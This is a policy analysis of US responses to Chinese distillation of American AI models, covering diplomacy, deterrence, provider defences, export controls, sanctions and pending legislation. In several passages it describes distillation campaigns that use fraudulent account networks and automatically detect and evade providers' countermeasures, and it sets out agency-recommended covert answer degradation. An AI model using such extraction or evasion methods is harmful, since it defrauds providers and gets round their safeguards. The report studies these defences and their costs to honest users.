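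The known penalty would be modest. The draft implied that a government which chose wrongly could lose its place in Pax Silica, whose members can take part in shared investments in AI projects. The United States has much more leverage through the supply of advanced chips, but it controls that supply through export licences, not Pax Silica.

The reported passages of the letter do not mention distillation, but the letter affects how other governments receive Washington's complaint about it. Before August, a ministry that stopped using a Chinese model could call this a technical security decision. Once Washington had asked governments to pick a side, the same decision might look like joining a bloc. That choice is harder for any country that trades heavily with China, even if its officials accept everything in the September advisory. A government that has already sided with the United States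 may find it easier, because restricting Chinese models shows its loyalty.

Responding to the draft, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told the state-run Global Times that Washington was drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market. The newspaper contrasted this with China's offers to developing countries, which include 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Both Washington and Beijing now make offers to third countries alongside their accusations.

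### Kazakhstan and the Chinese organisation

Stanciuc reported that WAICO grew from 29 signatories to 38 in its first month. Its founders include Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The Business Times noted that no founder belonged to the Group of Seven or the European Union, and argued that the organisation could shape the use of AI without formal authority.

Kazakhstan is the awkward case for Washington because it joined both the American Pax Silica initiative and the Chinese organisation WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration three weeks before WAICO was founded. In late October, Kazakhstan was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories in WAICO, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

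Kazakhstan's President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told a conference in Shanghai in July that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. According to RUSI, he stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general.

The United States and China both have something to offer Kazakhstan. A deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, would build a "data center valley" there, while local officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Kazakhstan also has some leverage. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia. Expelling it from a group devoted to secure supply chains would work against the group's purpose.

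By 13 September, a month after the draft letter became public, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported signals from Washington that Kazakhstan might not be able to stay in both groups. Kazakhstan had left neither group by late October. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told The Korea Times, "We don't want this binary choice."

Indonesia, which has the nickel and copper that AI hardware needs, has joined WAICO. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said the country should be able to belong to both camps and "choose the best system". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls such countries "swing countries" and argues that Beijing has to court them because it is building a coalition, whereas Washington already has a network of allies. That may explain why China offers training places while the United States drafts letters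 about commitment. His argument also suggests that the American approach will work least well on undecided governments.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15th, the day the Commerce Department released its rule on remote computing, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. It was the closest any group of partners had come to a joint position on the theft of AI technology.

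The text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits the signatories to jointly protect "sensitive technologies." These include software and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and whose "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would give someone a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. They also include technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could endanger the participants' security.

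The declaration mentions neither China nor distillation, but its second definition is broad enough to include distillation. Copying a closed model through false accounts could count as an unauthorised transfer of knowledge even if no court called it theft. American diplomats could therefore ask the other nine signatories for help with distillation without reopening the argument about property. But a signatory could reply that a model's answers are not a technology "essential" to a supply chain, and the text would not settle the dispute.

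The signatories also agreed to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, including one on AI security and resilience. That group could share records of proxy accounts or compare tests of Chinese models, giving partners their own evidence, as Britain had about Huawei. The declaration does not specify what any group must produce.

Most of Pax Silica's members, including the EU, Germany and Kazakhstan, did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. Those that signed had different reasons. India is worried about its supply of minerals, about 90 per cent of which are processed in China, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. The newspaper says the real test will be whether partners get better access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) emphasised the effort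 to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. A government can want secure supplies or protection for technology without holding any view on whether Moonshot copied Claude.

China's foreign ministry treated the declaration as aimed at Beijing. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said the next day that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings" over AI, according to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. Singapore, one of the ten signatories, had said in October that it was also considering joining WAICO. If it joins, the State Department will have to decide whether its statement about trusted partners applies to a signatory that hosts American AI companies.

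## Effects on the accused firms, Beijing and the US companies being copied

Even if a warning about distillation persuades no allies, it could deter the accused companies, push Beijing to restrain them, or help American companies protect their models. Governments have the same hopes when they name those behind cyber attacks. The American legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) lists stronger defences, deterrence, stability and the avoidance of conflict among the aims of public attribution. She argues that accusations are more likely to achieve these aims when many bodies, both private and governmental, make them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the US agencies have all complained about distillation, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them.

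### How an accusation might deter

A company that cares only about the result should not distill a closed model if its gain, G, is less than p × C, where C is the penalty and p is the probability of suffering it. A public accusation raises p a little by showing that American providers and agencies can trace a campaign to a company. It raises C only if customers, investors or officials treat the company worse afterwards.

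Customers have not obviously turned away from Chinese models as a group. Chen and Li cite OpenRouter data in which Chinese language models had higher weekly usage than American ones for 19 consecutive weeks up to 6 September. That puts the start of the run in the week of 27 April, the Monday after the State Department sent its cable. The figures cover only one service and were reported in a state-run newspaper, and the most-used model in the last of those weeks came from Tencent, which the agencies did not accuse.

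Research on accusations between states is also discouraging. *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2020) finds that states increasingly accuse one another of cyber operations, and that the accused invariably deny it or decline to comment, without changing their behaviour. One difficulty is that accusers seldom say which rule of international law the accused has broken. The September advisory doesn't cite one either, as the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse the six firms of violating companies' terms of use.

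Finnemore and Hollis prefer to study accusation as a broader practice, because an accuser may have aims other than shaming, such as gathering support for a rule that does not yet exist. Intelligence officials from the Five Eyes countries have defended public naming as a way to create norms and build coalitions, according to the security news site OODA Loop. Kello is more pessimistic in *Cyber legalism* (2021), describing a "punishment problem" in which Western leaders repeatedly warn about attacks that other countries keep carrying out. *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise concludes from experience since 2015 that agreement on norms is not enough, even when it is politically binding.

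### The fall in Chinese hacking after 2014

The best case for deterrence comes from an earlier dispute over commercial hacking. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant attributed years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five of the army's officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with hacking for commercial gain. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions for serious cyber attacks, and by September newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies.

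On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property for economic advantage. Nine months later, FireEye reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests had carried out 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the researchers recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

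Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) presented the fall as a sign that Beijing was keeping its promise. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, which does not fit that explanation well. The decline could have had several causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 agreement | Break-ins stayed low afterwards | The fall had begun a year earlier |
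| The 2014 indictment | The fall began within weeks | It charged officers from one army unit, while FireEye counted 72 groups |
| Xi's military reforms and anti-corruption campaign | Xi was centralising cyber operations and punishing private use of state resources | The main reorganisation of the armed forces came only at the end of 2015 |
| Better concealment | One group replaced tools that a public report had exposed | Another group apparently stopped attacking US targets altogether |
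| Late discovery | Victims often find break-ins months or years afterwards | The decline lasted nearly two years |

FireEye attributed the change to Xi's reforms, public exposure and US pressure. American intelligence officials largely agreed (Sanger, 2016, *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*). Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and later led FireEye, also gave some credit to the threat of sanctions, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. A senior Obama administration official would not yet say that China was fully complying.

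FireEye's count covered only its own customers and the networks it investigated, though the company believed these gave a reasonable picture. The blog emptywheel objected that FireEye had not shown where the decline occurred, and that the latest figures might rise as more companies discovered old break-ins. FireEye sells protection against hackers, which would normally give it a reason to exaggerate the threat, so its report of a decline is more believable.

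The fall did not end the complaints. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the NSA said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the 2015 agreement, and the next month US prosecutors charged two hackers with stealing companies' secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. They brought another such case in 2020, according to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews. On 26 August, the NSA (2026) warned about a different kind of Chinese activity, the hacking of military targets and critical infrastructure, which the 2015 promise never covered.

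The episode suggests that accusations can help change behaviour when the accusing government also brings criminal charges and credibly threatens sanctions, and when the accused leadership has its own reasons to change. Washington has threatened sanctions over distillation but does not appear to have charged anyone. Beijing also had more control over army officers than it has over Moonshot's staff. And hacking is a crime in China too, whereas Chinese ministries recommend distillation to industry, so Xi could renounce hacking more easily.

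### Beijing's replies

When Michael Kratsios published his memorandum in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called his claims "pure slander". In private meetings in Chengdu in July, however, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments.

A single US official gave the account of that answer, according to The Straits Times. China's Cyberspace Administration did not respond to Reuters, and the US Commerce Department only referred to earlier statements by other officials. The reported answer resembles Xi's position in 2015, when he accepted a rule against theft by hacking without admitting that China had broken one. A similar agreement on distillation would be harder to reach because the two governments disagree about whether distillation is theft. A rule against using false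 identities and stolen payment cards might be easier to agree on, because it does not depend on who owns a model's answers.

China's public reply to the September advisory was harsher. The Commerce Ministry said the United States was seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry" and threatened "resolute countermeasures", the Associated Press reported. The threat applied if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, and an accusation alone did not seem to meet that condition. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning rejected "unfounded accusations or smears" but called for more cooperation between the two countries on AI.

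Beijing could accuse the US of double standards, citing Elon Musk's admission that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models. A similar charge weakened the American campaign against hacking in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US surveillance just as Obama was preparing to confront Xi. Such a charge works even if the US is less guilty than China, as long as foreign audiences find the comparison plausible.

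American officials also sent mixed messages. The agencies argued that Chinese distillation campaigns threatened American technological leadership. On the day they published their advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Both statements could be true if distillation narrows the American lead without reversing it, but a Chinese executive could reasonably take Bessent's remark as a sign that Washington was not very alarmed.

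### What the accused companies did next

The early warnings seem to have done little to deter copying, though the known dates of alleged campaigns are only rough evidence. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February, yet the agencies say Moonshot went on to extract data from Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba began on 22 April, the day before the White House memorandum, and ran until 5 June, six weeks after Washington complained to Beijing.

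These dates do not show whether the September advisory had any effect. Alibaba was not yet on any public American list in April, so its staff may have thought the warnings concerned others. OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot on 30 September, three weeks after the advisory, but that date does not show when the conduct took place.

A fall in accusations would also be ambiguous, since the companies might have stopped or might have learned to hide better, like the group in FireEye's study that replaced its exposed tools. FireEye counted break-ins month by month using one definition, but nobody publishes a similar count for distillation. Anthropic's figures of 16 million exchanges in February and 28.8 million in June cover different companies and periods, so they do not show a trend.

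Some Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry which uses of foreign models are acceptable, the clearest sign that the warnings have reached them. According to The Straits Times, they asked because the subject had become politically sensitive. They were asking about a line close to the one US agencies draw between legitimate distillation and industrial-scale campaigns. Finnemore and Hollis are interested in this sort of effect, where people start to discuss where a rule lies even though their government denies the accusation.

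The evidence for the requests is slight, as only one person described them to Reuters, without naming the companies. The companies may have feared US sanctions, or trouble with their own government if their methods embarrassed it before a summit. If the ministry answers, its guidance could restrain them more than any American document, since a Chinese developer needs the ministry's goodwill. The ministry could also tell them that organised collection is acceptable.

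### The Trump–Xi meetings

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists four results of the first two meetings, none of them about distillation: new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs, a trade truce extended to 10 January 2027, and better communication about the risks of AI.

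The complaint about distillation is also absent from the reported outcome of the third meeting. China's account, as summarised in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, includes a promise of greater cooperation on AI and drug controls. Washington had not published its own account by then. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who have both pressed the complaint, sat beside Trump at the start of the talks, so someone may have raised it in private, though neither side announced this.

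There is also no public sign that distillation is on the agenda of the US–China AI dialogue announced in September. That may be deliberate, because a discussion of distillation would start with one side accusing the other, while officials can discuss how to warn each other of an AI accident without either side admitting fault.

Obama handled the hacking dispute differently. A week before Xi's visit in September 2015, he told business leaders that he was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on relations if the two countries did not settle the matter, and Xi's promise followed. In 2026 the security agencies issued their accusation two weeks before Xi's visit, but nothing suggests that Trump made good relations conditional on a settlement. When reporters asked him before he flew to Shenzhen how hard to press Beijing over technology, he said he did not think it wise to insult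 China just before arriving, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Chinese officials could conclude that Trump cares less about distillation than his agencies do.

### What the agencies told American companies to do

The September advisory can help American companies even if it persuades no one in Beijing. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that the companies detect suspicious use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and compare records with other providers.

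To improve detection, the agencies want providers to check customers' identities more carefully and to watch for single subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business. Identity checks require honest customers to hand over more personal information and may exclude people who lack the right documents. They are also less effective against a distiller who buys access through a cloud company or a reseller, because the American developer may never deal with the final customer.

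*US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) calls the advice on altering answers the most striking recommendation in operational terms, because it relies on deception where a provider would normally block the user. A banned distiller knows the provider has caught it and can return under another name. If the provider instead degrades its answers without notice, the distiller may keep paying for material that will make its student model worse.

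Help Net Security describes several ways to do this. The provider can shorten the reasoning in an answer, reach the same correct result by a different route, vary the style inconsistently, or pass the request to a weaker model. Most of these leave the final answer correct, which protects honest users and makes the change harder to detect. Distillers usually discard answers that fail an automatic check, so a wrong number would seldom end up in the training data, but a correct number with thin reasoning might.

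The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which means adding a measured amount of random noise to a system's outputs. Computer scientists developed it to hide whether any one person's record was in a dataset. It seems less suited to hiding a general skill, which a distiller learns from the pattern across many answers. More noise would hide more of that pattern, but it would also make the answers less accurate for all users.

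According to the agencies, the accused companies run quality checks to spot defensive countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. A company that sends the same question to Claude, GPT and Gemini can notice when one of them starts to give poorer answers, while a student or small business that uses only one model has nothing to compare it with. The accused companies may therefore be more likely than ordinary users to detect degraded answers meant to deceive them.

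### Honest users who look like distillers

Even a low rate of false alarms matters because distillers are rare among a provider's customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, roughly the number Anthropic gave for the campaign it linked to Alibaba. If its detection system catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other accounts, it will flag 22,500 distillers and 99,750 honest customers, so more than four in five flagged accounts will be innocent. If it wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 honest customers, it will flag about 1,000 of them, and 96 per cent of the flagged accounts will belong to distillers. These numbers are illustrative, and no provider has published its real error rates.

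The advice is unclear about how sure a provider must be before it acts. The agencies' summary recommends altering answers for "suspected" malicious attempts. Help Net Security reports that providers may route suspected operators to weaker models without telling them, but it describes altered answers as a response to confirmed activity. Hsiao says the recommendation applies when the provider has high confidence. Acting on mere suspicion will harm far more honest users than waiting for confirmation.

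Customers who unknowingly receive worse answers cannot appeal, as they could if they were notified of a suspension. The harm would be small if the answer concerned the wording of an email, but could be serious if it concerned a drug dose or the security of a program. Providers could reduce the harm by giving worse answers only to accounts they would otherwise ban, since those customers would have lost the service anyway.

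Safety researchers are especially likely to be mistaken for distillers, because they also send large numbers of structured questions automatically, often around the clock. If a provider secretly gave them a weaker model, they would publish results about the wrong one. The agencies therefore say that providers should tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. This works for the British and American government institutes, whose staff a provider knows, but it is less help to a university group that opens an ordinary account or a foreign ministry that quietly compares American and Chinese models before choosing a supplier.

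The US advice to secretly weaken some customers' answers could also make American models harder to sell abroad. In July, Rubio told US diplomats to answer foreign fears that Washington could cut off access to American AI. Two months later, three US agencies publicly advised American companies to give some customers weaker answers without telling them. A buyer in Jakarta or Warsaw has no reason to think its answers are being weakened, but it can't easily check. Companies could ease the worry by promising never to alter answers for verified business customers, but that would make verified accounts more valuable to anyone trying to copy the models.

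### Sharing information among laboratories

Distillers spread their requests across several providers so that no single company sees the whole campaign. If a developer collected three million answers in equal parts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using different account names, each company would see only a million. If the three compared records, they might find the same network addresses or the same surges of activity. According to Help Net Security, the agencies want companies to share data such as addresses, domains, the third-party services involved, and the volume and timing of queries. Companies could share all of this without revealing the text of their customers' conversations.

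The US companies began cooperating against copying before the government asked them to, so its warnings can at most have widened that cooperation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the arrangement and described the collaboration as rare. Its report came 17 days before Kratsios promised to help companies coordinate, and five months before the advisory.

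The agencies want help from cloud platforms and from services that pass requests to many models, both of which can see traffic that a model's developer cannot. Intelligence agencies may also know who is behind an intermediary. Kratsios had promised to share such information with companies, but the White House did not reply when Security Management, the magazine of ASIS International, asked for more details.

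The laboratories have a strong motive to cooperate against copying. US authorities estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The estimate is hard to check because it depends on how many users of cheap Chinese models would otherwise have paid for American ones. Some would have chosen a free open-weight model instead.

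Cooperation has its own risks. Competitors must be careful under competition law about what they tell each other, and a shared list of suspects could spread one company's mistake to all the others. If Anthropic wrongly flagged a programmer, GPT and Gemini might also become less helpful to that person, who might never learn why. The companies could limit the damage by sharing the evidence and judging it independently.

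## How warnings fit with export controls, sanctions and computing restrictions

Washington has tried to slow Chinese AI mainly by restricting chip exports. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, which leaves Chinese developers with less computing power for training. Distillation weakens that policy because a developer that trains its model on an American model's outputs needs less computing power of its own.

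Suppose a Chinese developer wants a correct solution to a hard programming problem, and its own model succeeds once in 200 attempts. On average, it must generate and check 200 answers to get one it can train on. If Claude succeeds every second time, the developer needs about two queries, which run on chips Anthropic pays for. The developer can also train four successive models on the same solution, which works out to half a query per model. These numbers are illustrative, but real savings like these would let a developer replace a lot of scarce computing with a few expensive answers.

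Chip controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to distil American models, because a developer short of chips gains more from work it does not have to do itself. But the controls also leave those companies less able to use the answers they collect, because training and running the student model takes chips.

### Why a query escapes the chip rules

Customs officers can stop a chip at a border, but a query to an AI model travels over the internet and can pass through any country, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Smugglers also evade the chip controls, and in March US prosecutors brought charges over a $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia chips to China. Smuggling a chip is an illegal export, whereas a paying customer who receives an answer from Claude has not exported a chip.

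In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an export control on the weights of advanced models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Commerce never enforced the control, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule on overseas computing formally removed it. The control would not have stopped distillation, because a distiller collects a model's answers and never receives its weights.

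In June, Commerce briefly imposed export controls on access to AI models, which led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis and a legal technology company sued. The department rescinded the controls but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". Such controls can stop distillers, but they also cut off every legitimate customer.

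### Six tools compared

| Tool | Proof required | Whom it binds | Reach abroad | Main cost to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | None set by law | Nobody | Anyone who reads it | Lost credibility if it contains errors |
| Démarche | None set by law | Nobody | The government that receives it | Diplomatic goodwill |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Anyone supplying items that US export rules cover | Wide, since the rules follow American goods and technology | Lost sales; customer checks by cloud companies and model platforms |
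| Financial sanctions | A declared emergency and a file on each target, often classified | US citizens and companies | Wide, since most large foreign banks need dollars | Disrupted payments, hosting and licensing |
| Licences for overseas computing | Knowledge that a data centre serves a Chinese company above a set limit | Chip suppliers and data centres | Worldwide | Lost chip sales; friction with host countries |
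| Civil suit | That the claim is more likely true than not | The defendant | Weak if its staff and assets are in China | Legal fees; disclosure of company records |

By early December 2026, US officials had issued public warnings, told diplomats to raise the matter abroad, sent a message to Beijing and begun licensing overseas computing. None of these steps requires proof that a particular firm copied a particular model. The computing rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil anything. Neither the Commerce Department nor the Treasury appears to have punished a company for distillation, and no American laboratory appears to have sued any of the six accused firms.

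### Bessent's threat

On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026). In a post that week he wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" once distillation became intellectual property theft, Axios reported.

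Bessent's claim about watermarks is hard to assess. Anthropic did not begin marking Claude's text until August, so he may have meant another provider's watermark, or used the word loosely for signs such as a Chinese model calling itself Claude. The security agencies did not mention watermark evidence when they described the six firms' conduct in September.

In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, an article in a student political magazine, was still urging the government to carry out its threat to put the laboratories on the Entity List. On 24 November Commerce added Singapore-based Megaspeed International and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list, but for a different reason. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Commerce listed the three entities under Malaysia over a "significant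 risk" of diverting advanced computing hardware.

No distiller is on the list, and diplomacy is a likelier reason than lack of proof. Washington and Beijing were extending a trade truce, and China wants the United States to remove more than 1,000 Chinese firms from such lists, according to The Next Web. Listing DeepSeek or Alibaba would target a well-known Chinese company, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures. Lack of proof probably would not prevent a listing, because a committee of officials can add a company by majority vote and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review.

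The legal case for financial sanctions is less settled. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, authorises sanctions for stealing trade secrets, but American courts have not decided whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. The president could instead declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which does not require them to be. Fedasiuk thinks existing law is enough. He would punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself, because anyone with access to a model's answers can turn them into training data, so a ban would be unenforceable.

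### What a listing would mean for open-weight models

The Entity List restricts what others may supply to a company, but not what they may receive from it. If Commerce listed Moonshot AI, a hospital in Jakarta could still download Kimi K3, run it on its own servers and train it further, but it would need a US licence to send Moonshot a server full of Nvidia chips. Axios says a listing would cut off US access without a licence, which is true of American goods going to the company but not of models coming from it.

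The US Commerce Department put Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, citing its help with China's military modernisation. The company has continued to release open-weight models, and US government evaluators tested its GLM-5.2 model this year.

A listing could still affect foreign users indirectly. Many people get Chinese models through American platforms, which would have to check their dealings with the listed company and might decide that hosting its models was not worth the effort. Users who pay the company to run the model could get slower service if the company lost access to computers abroad. New versions might also arrive later, though users could keep the ones they had.

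Blocking sanctions would go further by barring Americans from dealing with a blocked company's property. Just Security notes that this raises hard questions for US firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. It is unclear whether a copy downloaded under a permissive licence still counts as the developer's property. IEEPA also bars the president from regulating the exchange of "informational materials", and a company could argue that published weights qualify. The sanctions would not directly bind foreign users, but a cloud company in Singapore with American customers might stop offering the model to avoid the risk.

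### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, but it still needed approval from the full House, the Senate and the president. Its supporters may try to add it to the annual defence authorisation bill. By early December there was no public sign that it had become law.

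The bill targets entities that use "improper query-and-copy techniques" on American models. The draft that Bloomberg saw covered entities in China and Russia, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Under that draft, an American company such as xAI, which has admitted partly distilling OpenAI's models, would not face penalties.

Within 180 days of the bill's enactment, the administration would have to identify the companies that had carried out such extraction and the providers of fraudulent account networks that had helped them. It would also have to say where they operated, what help they had received from governments, and how much distillation had contributed to their models. It would report to Congress 30 days later and update the report annually for three years.

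The administration would publish the companies' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Officials would then have to vote on whether to add each company, and certain majority-owned affiliates, to the Entity List. The president could also choose to block a company's property under IEEPA. Just Security favours this discretion because it leaves room to bargain. The required vote would still make it harder for an administration to quietly avoid a decision.

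Critics object to how the bill defines the offence and to how little evidence it requires. The bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, according to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a report on a Taiwanese news site. Each company writes its own terms and can change them, so OpenAI could alter who risks a federal sanction by editing its terms. The critics want the offence to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which is close to the conduct that the security agencies condemned in September. They also want a public summary of the evidence for every name on the list, because otherwise the government might rely on accusations from the companies that own the models.

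That last change would help American diplomats, because foreign officials would find a published case for each name more useful than another general warning.

In October, members of both parties proposed a milder measure than H.R. 8283, which is meant to punish firms that copy American models. Their bill would help American companies defend themselves by producing federal guidance on distillation and bringing companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

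### The November rule on overseas computing

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began selling computing power to China.

On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, released a rule against remote access to American AI technology. The bureau disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. "Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI. The Treasury therefore helped write a broad restriction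 on Chinese computing while it had still not carried out its threat of sanctions for distillation.

The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to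 US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts it at about 750.

DeepSeek V3's final training run used 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take more than five months on 750 comparable chips. Kimi K3 has about four times as many weights as V3. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to pretraining a flagship model, but much less of one to fine-tuning an existing model on distilled answers, which needs far less computing. A company could rent a few hundred chips for fine-tuning without its supplier needing a licence under this part of the rule.

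A developer cannot easily get around the limit by splitting a large training run, because BIS adds together data centres that share computing resources or workloads. The rule also covers a data centre that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

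Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain reporting requirements. Holland & Knight says a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

Data centres already selling this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. In guidance of 1 December, BIS confirmed that some of them must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and said it would review requests case by case, VOA reports. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that shipments already on their way on 19 November may go ahead under the old rules if they arrive by 21 December. Nobody can tell how much computing Chinese companies will lose until officials decide the first licence applications.

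The administration has loosened some chip controls while tightening others. In January it moved exports of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States and require a list of remote users in China and certain other countries. A Chinese company may therefore get permission to import an H200 while a data centre in Johor loses permission to rent one out.

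### How a warning prepares a penalty

A warning can make a later penalty easier to impose because it makes it harder for companies to claim ignorance. Under US export rules, a supplier's liability often depends on what it knew, and "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day. A supplier that sees a warning sign published by BIS and goes ahead anyway has a much weaker defence.

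The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spent 18 months using warnings and guidance to prepare suppliers for the November 2026 computing rule, which set a limit and a deadline. In May 2025 it said that training AI models for Chinese companies could be a warning sign of military use, and that foreign companies that did such training could be added to the Entity List. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, it told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips going to Chinese-owned companies abroad, and told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using their chips "until further notice" (BIS, 2026).

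The notice was not consistent, however. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that the bureau now claims its rules have prohibited such remote computing since 2023. It points out that the 2023 rule did not mention rented computing, and that in 2025 BIS dropped rules that would have limited it. A data centre in Malaysia could reasonably have thought its business was lawful.

Unlike the warnings about distillation, the May 2025 guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips was backed by existing law. US rules forbid anyone to use an item they know was made or supplied in breach of export rules. BIS believed Huawei had probably needed a US licence for its Ascend chips and did not have one. It therefore warned companies everywhere that using the chips "risks violating" US law, and told them to check with the supplier first, as Mondaq reports. Within days a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system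 running on Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the announcement a day later without explanation. Beijing warned that companies enforcing the American guidance might break Chinese law.

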